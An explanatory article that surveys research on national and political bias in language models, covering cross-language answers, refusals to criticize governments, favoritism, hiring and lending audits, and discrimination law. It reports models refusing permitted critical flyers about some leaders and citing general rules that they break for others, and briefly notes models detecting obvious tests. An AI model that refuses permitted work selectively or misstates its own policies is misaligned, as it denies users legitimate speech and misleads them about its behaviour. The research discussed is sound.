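The researchers placed two conflicting articles about an invented band, one in English and one in Chinese, in a collection of up to 25,000 words of news. For example, the English article might name John Delcroft as the original singer, and the Chinese article John Quellman. The researchers asked who the singer was, then swapped the articles' languages and asked again. A model that answers "Quellman" the first time and "Delcroft" the second has given the Chinese article's answer both times. If it names the same person twice, the answer depended on something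 other than language.

The models almost never mentioned the contradiction. With the longest collections, GPT-5.2 gave both names in only 13 of 2,400 answers. The prompt asked for only a full name, which discourages explanation, but the models still didn't mention most contradictions when the researchers removed that instruction. The researchers also set the reasoning models to their lowest effort level, and more reasoning might have helped.

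Nearly all the models tended not to use the Russian article. They could find the same kind of information when every article was in Russian, so the cause wasn't poor reading of Russian. In the longest collections, they also tended to choose Chinese articles. The pattern was broadly similar in Chinese and Western models. Several models also chose articles in the language of the question more often. GPT-5 Nano rarely chose the Russian article unless the question was in Russian.

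The paper concludes that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases, but this appears to be a miscalculation. It divides the highest count for any language pair, 97 cases for English and Russian in GPT-5 Mini, by 1,200, the number of comparisons across all ten pairs. Each pair has only 120, so language decided about 81% of GPT-5 Mini's English–Russian comparisons, with English winning 93 times and Russian four. This is the most extreme result, but it shows that language can matter far more than the paper suggests.

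The invented facts were about singers, editors and company heads, so the study doesn't show that answers about governments shift in the same way. But chatbots with web search read sources in several languages. If two governments' media give different accounts of a border clash, a chatbot could present a different account as fact depending on the language of the question, without mentioning that the sources disagree.

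## Which governments models will criticize and whose side they take

Models can also treat governments differently within a single language. A model may write a flyer against one president but refuse to write one against another, or judge its developer's home government more favorably than a rival government. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to rule on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, tested the first behavior in detail.

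### Flyers, limericks and opinions

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compared five "restrictive" jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five "permissive" ones that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The study used four targets in each jurisdiction: a named leader, a high office, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole.

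The researchers wrote seven prompt templates. Two asked for criticism of the target, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked yes-or-no questions: whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. Of the last two, one asked for an argument that violence against the target is justified, and the other asked for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

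The researchers sent each of 280 prompts five times to ten models from six companies, for a total of 14,000 requests. Technical failures reduced this to 13,524 responses. All prompts were in English and were sent through an API in March 2026, from an internet address in Australia, with the cloud providers' extra content filters turned off. The researchers counted any response that did not do the task as a refusal, including flyers that praised their target and opinions that never reached a yes or no. LLM judges classified the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390.

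| Request | Refusal rate, permissive | Refusal rate, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Material about violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the requests for criticism show a clear gap between restrictive and permissive jurisdictions. The odds of a refusal (refusals divided by other responses) were about 0.52 for restrictive jurisdictions and 0.16 for permissive ones, a ratio of about 3. The ratio is 8.6 in the Board's statistical analysis, which allows for differences among models, jurisdictions and targets. This ratio is higher partly because the raw figures mix models that refuse often with models that never refuse. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

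The interval also doesn't account for how the researchers chose the jurisdictions. They picked the restrictive ones partly because these come up often in debates about online censorship, and models may associate such places with forbidden speech more strongly than equally repressive countries that people seldom discuss. Freedom House, which rates political freedom, classes the five restrictive jurisdictions as "not free" and the other five as "free", so the study has no cases in between. With ten hand-picked jurisdictions, the study can show a difference between these two groups but not that refusals rise worldwide as speech laws get stricter.

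### Large differences between models

The text of the report gives refusal rates for flyers and limericks for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

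The developer's country explains little of this variation. The American models Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick refused as many requests about restrictive jurisdictions as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash behaved quite differently, although the same company makes both.

The report's other figures for individual models may be unreliable, because a table that compares Taiwan with the other four permissive jurisdictions contradicts the text. For example, the table shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing 25% of the Taiwan requests, but the text reports no refusals for that model. Averaging each row over the five permissive jurisdictions suggests that the Board swapped some labels. The two Gemini rows fit the text's rates for the DeepSeek models, the two DeepSeek rows fit the Gemini models, and the GPT-5 mini row fits GPT-5.2. The Board does not appear to have published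 a correction.

Taiwan also stands out in the averages over all ten models, which don't depend on the labels. Models refused 23.5% of requests to criticize Taiwanese targets, compared with about 11% for Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a rate of 45% for China. The Claude models, whose rows seem to be labeled correctly, had the largest gaps between Taiwan and the other four. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% and 7.5%, respectively.

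Taiwan protects political speech well, so its laws can't explain this result, which counts against the idea that models simply follow local law. Perhaps the models treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because so much writing about it concerns the dispute with China, but the study didn't test that.

### Rules for some leaders only

Models often explained a refusal by citing a general rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It then wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles III. The table shows how often three of the models refused, out of five flyers requested against each named leader.

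| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (United States) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III (United Kingdom) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
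| Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Norodom Sihamoni (Cambodia) | not given | 5 | 5 |

Gemini 3 Pro, too, cited a rule against attacking world leaders when it refused to write a flyer about Xi, though it wrote all five about Trump. The Board could find no such rules and warns that a model's account of its own behavior is unreliable. A user who asks for only one flyer can't tell that the model writes them about other leaders, so the refusal looks like a neutral policy.

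### Why models might refuse

Training text is one possible cause. Much of what people write about Thailand's king mentions the law against insulting him, so a model may learn to treat criticism of him as illegal. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to write flyers about the Thai and Cambodian kings, its reasoning almost always mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting royalty.

Caution about the user's safety could also explain these refusals. Someone in Bangkok can go to prison for writing a flyer that would be harmless in London. Most of the models refused flyers more often than limericks, which would fit a reaction to the risks of public protest.

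The wording of the prompt makes this explanation more plausible than the Board allows. Each flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the target's jurisdiction, and nothing in the prompt mentioned Australia. A model asked about a protest in Thailand could reasonably infer that the user was there. This matters because the Board's central charge is "censorship-by-proxy", meaning that models extend restrictive laws to people living outside the jurisdictions where those laws apply. Its example is a group in Brisbane that wants to demonstrate against events in China or Saudi Arabia, but none of the prompts described a protest in Brisbane. Pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the protest was in Bangkok or Brisbane would test the charge directly. The limericks don't have this problem, but the headline figures combine them with the flyers.

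A third possible explanation is that developers train their models to stay out of politics everywhere, which would fit GPT-5.2's nearly equal refusal rates for the two groups. The identical refusal rates for opinions also suggest general policies, since the models that avoided political opinions mostly did so for both groups. Companies also tell users to obey local laws, and training meant to enforce that rule could make a model too cautious about countries with strict laws.

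Governments may also have asked for restrictions, or companies may have tried to avoid trouble with them. Chinese developers have to follow content rules that cover political subjects. The study offers no evidence of government requests for the American models. Suzor, one of the Board members who led the research, writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that inadequate checking by companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects.

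An outside test can't separate these causes because each can lead to the same refusal. The model's own explanation doesn't help, since it may mention a law even if that law didn't affect the training. Comparing base and post-trained versions, as Bladon and Bent did for national favoritism, would show at which stage the refusals appear. Learning why a developer trained a model that way would require the company's instructions to raters and its records of contact with governments. The Board asks companies to disclose how they respond to government requests and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer.

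The companies have not offered an explanation. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reports that several did not immediately reply to questions from the Associated Press on the day the study came out. Four weeks later, Meta declined to comment to *Fortune*, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond (Osmonbekov).

The Board has its own interest in the subject. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out that the Board wants to extend its role to AI companies, none of which has publicly accepted its offer. The Board also depends on funding from Meta, whose Llama model was among those tested, although it states that Meta had no part in the research. The report includes the prompts, so others can repeat the test.

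### A refusal is not an endorsement

Answers to the opinion questions suggest that these refusals don't reflect sympathy for the governments concerned. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi, but whenever it gave a yes or no on whether to support a leader or institution in a restrictive jurisdiction, it answered no. Across all ten models, answers that took a position were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones.

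The models were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments than against permissive ones. The Board counts this answer as favorable to the government, but it may only mean that protesting is dangerous. The explanations mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 such answers about restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 12% of the 145 about permissive ones.

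DeepSeek's answers about China are harder to explain as caution. DeepSeek V3.2 gave the favorable answer to all 60 opinion questions about Chinese targets, including those about job performance and support. DeepSeek R1 gave the favorable answer 84% of the time for China, 67% for Cambodia and only 2% for Turkey, so it did not favor every restrictive government.

A low score can also reflect a model's tendency to criticize most governments rather than hostility toward one. Grok 4 Fast was favorable in just 2% of its answers about China, but its figure for Chile was also 2%. It seems to answer unfavorably about most governments, with Taiwan, at 49%, as a notable exception.

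### Do models favor their home countries?

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) tested for favoritism more directly in *Do language models favor their home countries?* by asking four models to rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable). They surveyed models from DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France, and OpenAI and xAI in the United States through APIs in early March 2025. The paper calls the OpenAI model GPT-4o in some places and GPT-4o mini in others.

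DeepSeek appears to favor China when its ratings are compared with other models' ratings, but not when they are compared with each other. The researchers found that it rated Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin significantly higher than the three Western models did. However, it consistently rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and it placed Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Among countries and regions, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest.

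Both results are compatible with a shared starting point. All four models gave Russia and China their lowest ratings, perhaps because they learned from much of the same English text, but DeepSeek rated China more favorably than the others did. Its ratings of Xi and China rose further when the questions were in Chinese, which fits the language gap that Waight and colleagues found.

The Western models showed little sign of favoring their own side. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok gave the lowest ratings of the four models to most leaders, including Trump. But it rated Ukraine's Volodymyr Zelenskyy very highly, contrary to the stated views of xAI's owner, Elon Musk.

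Chang and colleagues collected between 1,200 and 10,000 responses from each of four models. With that many responses, even a small difference between two models can be statistically significant. But only one of the models is from China and only one is from France, so the study can't establish how Chinese or French models behave in general.

The researchers also tested whether a favorable attitude makes a model more likely to accept falsehoods. They assigned GPT-4o and DeepSeek a rating of a leader, from 1 to 5, and then asked how far the model agreed with false statements, such as the flattering claim that Putin had knelt before Xi in Moscow. Higher assigned ratings led to more agreement with flattering falsehoods. Lower ratings led to more agreement with hostile ones in most cases, but this effect was much weaker in GPT-4o. DeepSeek rejected the hostile statements about Xi and Macron at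 every assigned rating.

This shows that an assigned attitude can affect both models' judgments of fact. It doesn't show that their default ratings have the same effect, and there was only one flattering and one hostile statement about each leader.

When asked to rate Xi, DeepSeek also produced reasoning about needing to avoid comment on China's domestic policies. Chang and colleagues treat this as direct evidence of a built-in restriction. The reasoning is a useful clue, but the Oversight Board's warning about models' explanations applies here too. It might reflect a developer's instruction or a pattern learned from cautious Chinese text.

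### The same text under another nationality

A model can also favor or disfavor a country's people when it judges what they write. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*), Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on 24 social, political and health topics. Some prompts named no source, while others attributed the same statements to another language model or to a person of a stated nationality. Each model assessed each statement ten times, for a total of 192,000 assessments.

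When statements had no source attached, the four models mostly agreed with one another. Attributing a statement to a Chinese person lowered the scores in all four, and the drop was especially large in DeepSeek's model.

DeepSeek's result is the opposite of what simple home-country favoritism would predict. The result may reflect a tendency to treat Chinese authors as less credible, but a model might also have marked down statements, such as support for Taiwan's independence, that didn't fit the views typically associated with Chinese people. Either way, the score no longer depends only on the text. Anyone who uses a model to assess writing should leave out the author's nationality unless the task requires it.

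### When a government does the testing

Governments have begun testing foreign models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. CAISI found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as a set of American models.

According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones on one set of questions. The behavior was rare in both languages, even though the Chinese rate was more than double the English rate.

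In December 2025, CAISI published a similar test of Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed on average with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points on each question. The figure was about 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. These scores can't be compared with DeepSeek's in the September report because CAISI had since enlarged its set of questions. CAISI also describes a high score as censorship, but the score measures agreement with talking points, so a heavily censored model that refused every question might still score zero.

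CAISI, which ran the test, is not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and its duties include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results, he called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the Oversight Board's results for DeepSeek on China are consistent with them. But CAISI's lack of neutrality affects what the test looks for. The score counts only Chinese Communist Party narratives, so a model's score would not change if it repeated misleading claims by the American government.

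A more recent private test had more mixed results. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes how Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in several languages. Some Chinese models openly criticized the government. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others.

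The two testers also use different baselines. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning toward China if it agrees with official positions, or if it portrays the government positively by the standards of Western liberal democracy. An accurate statement can therefore count as leaning toward China if Beijing agrees with it. CAISI's count for DeepSeek covers only inaccurate or misleading narratives, which is closer to a test of accuracy. However, an American government agency decides which narratives those are.

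## Decisions about individual people

Employers, lenders and universities can use a language model to assess people. Researchers test whether a model treats people from different countries alike by using *matched applications*, pairs of prompts that differ only in the applicant's nationality, birthplace, name or language. They repeat the test with many résumés or requests, then compare the scores or the share of applicants selected.

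The method comes from studies of human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries that found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination. Most tests of models change the name, which is a clue to ethnicity but only indirectly to nationality. For example, an applicant with a Vietnamese name on an Australian résumé may have been born in Sydney.

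### How order and chance can mislead

Suppose a model chooses between two applications that are identical except that one is from a Dane and the other is from a Chadian. It picks the Dane 80% of the time when the Dane comes first and 40% when the Dane comes second. A tester who always puts the Dane first will report a strong preference for Danes, and one who always puts the Chadian first will report a preference for Chadians. Averaging the two orders gives 60%, a moderate preference for the Dane, and coming first raises either applicant's rate 20 points above their average. If it raised the rate by only 10 points, the Dane would be picked 70% of the time when first and 50% when second, and the second tester would find no bias.

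Chance can also create an apparent gap or hide a real one. Suppose a model assesses one applicant at a time and accepts each half the time, whatever the nationality. If a tester tries each version of a résumé 20 times, the two acceptance rates will differ by 15 points or more in about 43% of such tests. If the model's true acceptance rates are 60% for Danes and 50% for Chadians, the Danes will do no better in nearly a third of tests. More repetitions make the result more reliable, but only for that one résumé, so a good audit also varies the applications.

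Real models show such order effects. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only in the applicant's name, which was varied to suggest different races and genders. None of 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. Coming first in a list of four moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect on the rankings.

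The models also detected obvious tests. They ranked otherwise identical candidates equally every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore placed the matched candidates among others of varying quality, and again found no reliable difference. The hiring results were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study, but the lending and triage results were not.

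Allowing a tie can affect the result even more than the order of the candidates. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 versions of Australian résumés with clues to an Anglo, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese or First Nations background. When nine open models had to choose between two versions, minority candidates in one comparison were selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, far below the 0.8 that US regulators treat as a warning sign. The gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie. A tie could hide a slight preference, but in a separate test that scored each résumé alone, minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

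### Judging by a place or a name alone

Models show much clearer differences when they have little other information. In February 2026, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, published *Never tell an AI you're from Naples* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). Kayser-Bril asked four open-weight models (Google's Gemma 3, a Mistral model, the French Lucie and the Polish PLLuM) which of two cities has more intelligent people, and scored the answers much as Kerche and colleagues did for countries.

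All four models ranked Stockholm and Vienna at or near the top and Sofia, Marseille and Naples near the bottom. The correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, so someone from Naples could be at a similar disadvantage with several employers that use different models. The models did not favor their developers' own cities.

Kayser-Bril also asked the models to rank cities by a nonsense word, "applestogliggogistest", and every model did. Lucie and PLLuM seemed to put Vienna or Stockholm first for almost any quality. Only Gemma's ranking of the "most stupid" cities was the opposite of its ranking of the most intelligent. For some of these models, the test therefore probably measured a general tendency to favor certain city names more than an association between those cities and intelligence. The models also ranked cities rather than applicants, and Kayser-Bril calls an effect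 on real résumés plausible but hard to quantify.

*Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2026) tested how GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 judge people when given only their names. The paper appeared at a student workshop of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The study combined first and last names into 5,000 full names for each of nine groups, such as Chinese, Iranian, Russian, Thai and White American. The models predicted each person's score in a math competition and rated the person's authenticity. The prompts were in English, Chinese or Thai, and names in the Chinese and Thai prompts appeared either in Latin letters or in the script of the prompt.

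DeepSeek's math ranking hardly changed with language or script. It always put Chinese names first and Russian names second, with White, Hispanic and Black names at the bottom. For GPT-4o mini, the script mattered more than the language. When the prompt was in Thai, Chinese names came first in Latin letters but sixth in Thai script. GPT-4o mini's authenticity ratings were even less stable, with Thai names last in English and first in Thai.

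For GPT-4o mini's math predictions, the average correlation between rankings in Latin and other scripts was 0.66, so the order changed considerably but didn't reverse, although the study describes some rankings as inversely correlated across scripts. The study mostly reports rankings, which don't show how large the gaps are. The largest penalty was in the math scores DeepSeek predicted for Black names, which were more than seven points below average. A school that already has an applicant's math results would have no reason to ask a model to predict them.

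Script also made a large difference in a more practical task. *MortarBench* (2026), which tests models that assist with American mortgage applications, added payments from invented people to bank statements and asked which deposits "could be of foreign origin". Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 15.7% of payments from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names. The rate was 46.4% for Spanish and French names and 92.4% for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. When those names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script were written in Latin letters, the rate fell to 52.9%. GPT-5.5 flagged 70% of these payments when the names were in their original script and none when they were in Latin letters.

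A name in Chinese script is some evidence that a payment came from abroad, and the word "could" allows a broad answer, but many people with such names live and bank in the United States. A flag is not a loan refusal, though it could lead to more questions and delay for applicants whose relatives or employers have foreign names.

### Decisions with more information

The gaps are mostly small or inconsistent when a model sees a full job application. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 models would call back applicants with typically White or Black American names, using 24,024 matched pairs per model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. The later models showed no clear gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. These results concern race within one country, but they show that the direction of bias can change between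 model generations.

Keita and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of national origin by including Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions of 2,484 résumés. Five older or smaller models estimated a salary for each version. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent, and they are hard to interpret because the Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions listed an extra language, which an employer might reasonably value. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or the caste associated with Indian surnames in four models. They cite a 2025 study of Indian interview transcripts that found no significant effect of names associated with particular regions.

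Loan decisions can also favor minorities. In one test in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), stating a minority ethnicity instead of a majority one improved an applicant's result with Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.060, although the model's reasoning seldom mentioned ethnicity. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues gave four small models real American mortgage applications and changed only whether the neighborhood was mostly White. They concluded that auditors should compare the reasons for denial as well as approval rates, because the reasons can differ even when approval rates are equal. Telling the models to avoid bias increased the disparity in denials for the vague reason "Other".

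Nationality itself was part of the application in *Digital Gatekeepers*, by Mao and Zhao (2025). They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 10,000 pairs of invented immigrants to the United States and asked which one to admit. The profiles varied in nine ways, including country of origin, education and job plans. An earlier experiment had given people the same task. From either set of choices, a statistical model estimates a weight *β* for each country relative to India. If two applicants are otherwise identical and one is Indian, the chance that the other wins is

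*P* = *e*^*β* / (1 + *e*^*β*)

Among human participants, the weight for Iraqis was −0.63, which gives a 35% chance. The table shows the weights for four countries converted to chances in the same way.

| Applicant's country | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| Mexico | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Sudan | 42% | 48% | 58% |
| Iraq | 35% | 48% | 59% |

The penalty that people gave Iraqi and Sudanese applicants nearly disappeared in GPT-3.5 and reversed in GPT-4. An applicant's country also mattered far less than their job plans. By the same formula, GPT-4 would about 99% of the time choose an applicant with an American job contract over an otherwise identical one who planned to look for work.

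Mao and Zhao nevertheless conclude that the models hold stereotypes about nationality, mainly because both models rated Germany and France above Poland in interviews. GPT-4's choices don't fit that conclusion, since it favored Poles slightly more than Germans.

Models can treat people equally when they consider requests one at a time but show a strong preference when they must choose between two people. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) told five models to act as a professor whom researchers from 112 countries ask for an article, a dataset or a CV. In a pilot, the models saw one request at a time and approved every one. When they could help only one of two people, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the Global South 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80% and GPT-4o 75%. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n, chose that person only 30% and 15% of the time,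 respectively.

The order of the two people had a large effect here as well. In a typical version of the task, Llama chose the person from the South 5% of the time when the Northerner came first and 52% when the Southerner came first. The three large models mostly favored people from poorer countries, and their preference for the South was weak or absent when the two countries had equal incomes. A professor can email the article to both people, but if only one could have it, favoring the person from the poorer country might be defensible.

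### Advice that changes with the language

Students decide for themselves where to apply, but a model's advice can influence their choice. In *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked three models for advice on universities, travel and relocation in six languages. Each prompt listed three options, which the model discussed and scored out of 10. GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 points in English and 10 in Chinese.

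The average differences were much smaller. The table shows how much higher a country's average score was in its own language than across all six languages.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| South Korea | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Japan | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| France | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Germany | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| United States | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
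| United Kingdom | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Nearly all the differences favor the country whose language the user writes in, and the advantage is largest for the East Asian countries. Asking the models to explain their scores did not reliably reduce the advantage. Without explanations, China's advantage fell to 0.19 in GPT-3.5 but stayed at 0.54 in GPT-4.

This is bias if the baseline is consistency across languages. It may still be sensible advice, because someone who writes in Korean can probably study in Seoul without learning a new language. The prompts didn't state where the student was from, so the models may have guessed. The averages also don't show how often the difference changed which of the three universities ranked first.

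*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), by Brant, Kühn and Pang, found that naming a country in the prompt had only a small effect on how difficult models rated exam questions. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and o3, to rate 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam, and added the words "students in" followed by one of seven countries. The shifts were statistically significant, but the countries' average ratings differed by only about 0.35 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The models' general errors were much larger. With no country in the prompt, GPT-4o underestimated difficulty by about 1.8 points.

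A small shift isn't automatically fair in this task, because a question may really be harder for students whose schools don't teach the subject, and a useful estimate would reflect that. Only the small Llama 3 model's shifts followed the seven countries' ranking in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds.

### From simulations to real decisions

None of these tests examined a deployed system's role in a decision about a real applicant. Some used real material, such as the mortgage records, but the researchers wrote the prompts and the results didn't affect anyone's loan. An employer's software may remove names, combine the model's score with other filters, or leave the choice to a recruiter who ignores the score. Removing names may not hide an applicant's background. The models Chen and Xiao tested identified the intended background from descriptions of activities and interests about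 76% of the time, even though every résumé listed English as the only language.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) uses real résumés to compare several language models with a hiring model already in production. Real résumés are closer to actual use than invented applicants, but comparing models doesn't show who gets hired. Gao and colleagues also report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California let a class action proceed against Workday, whose screening software many large companies use. The plaintiffs allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, not against people of particular nationalities, and the ruling didn't decide whether they are right. To measure national bias in a system like Workday's, an auditor would need applicants' nationalities and qualifications, the software's scores and the employers' final decisions.

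## When the bias amounts to discrimination

Suppose a model scores two job applications that are identical except for nationality, and gives the Danish applicant 80 points and the Chadian applicant 72. By the standard of equal treatment, the gap is national bias. In law, discrimination usually has four elements: one person or group fares worse than another, the two differ in a legally protected trait, that trait is linked to the worse result, and there is no adequate justification.

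When two applications differ only in nationality, a difference in outcome shows both that one applicant was treated worse and that nationality was the reason. Outside an experiment, both are harder to prove. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Maryland parents who claim that a school district designed a race-neutral policy to disadvantage Asian American children. The case was dismissed because these children were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. In October 2026, the US Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a group that claims a neutral policy targeted it must also show disproportionate harm.

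Whether a justification is adequate depends on the job. An employer can require fluent Danish for work with Danish customers, but a birthplace in Chad is a poor reason to assume that an applicant doesn't speak it.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact.

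If a model takes eight points off a job application because it mentions Chad, this is direct discrimination. A model might instead ignore birthplace but take off eight points for any degree from a university that rarely appears in its training text. That rule applies to everyone, but Chadians would lose points more often than Danes. This is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify the rule, for example by showing that the deduction helps predict who will do the job well.

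In the United States, disparate-treatment cases usually depend on the decision-maker's motive, which is hard to establish when the bias comes from a model. A model has no motive that a court could examine, and the employer may not know that nationality affects the model's output. EU law doesn't require intent for direct discrimination.

American law may still apply to such a case. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids unequal treatment "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, interprets "because of" to mean that the trait must have changed the outcome. Matched applications test whether it did, so a court could treat an employer's reliance on the lower score as disparate treatment, although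 the question is unsettled.

### What makes discrimination wrong

Philosophers disagree about why discrimination is wrong, and the answer affects which model outputs are objectionable. Suppose the pass mark is 60, so both applicants get an interview, and nobody sees the scores.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off. On this view, the hidden eight-point gap is not wrong in itself, because it made no one worse off, but it would become wrong if the employer raised the pass mark to 75.

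Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans people depends on what it expresses in its social context, including any history of mistreating the group, and not on the intent behind it. Marking down Chadian applicants could therefore be wrong even if none of them lost an interview because of it.

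In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals. It can do this by helping to keep a group subordinate, by restricting people's freedom to make choices without worrying about how others see a trait such as their origin, or by denying them something they need to take part in society as equals. Moreau applies this account to both direct and indirect discrimination, so a neutral rule can wrong people without demeaning them. On this account, one hidden score would matter little unless it belonged to a wider pattern.

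All three accounts have trouble with some cases. If a bigoted employer rejects an applicant and the firm collapses a week later, the applicant may be better off, but the rejection still seems wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that the practice harms others. Hellman's view requires judging what an act expresses, which is especially difficult when a program produces the text and its readers come from many cultures. Moreau's account covers more cases but gives less guidance when its considerations conflict.

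### Why nationality is legally awkward

"Nationality" can mean the country a person comes from or the citizenship that person holds. Laws often protect the former and not the latter.

| Law | Ethnic or national origin | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| UN convention on racial discrimination (1965) | Protected | Not protected as such |
| US Title VII (1964) | Protected | Not protected as such |
| EU treaties | Left to other rules | Protected between EU citizens |
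| EU Race Directive (2000) | Ethnic origin protected | Excluded |
| British Equality Act (2010) | Protected | Protected |

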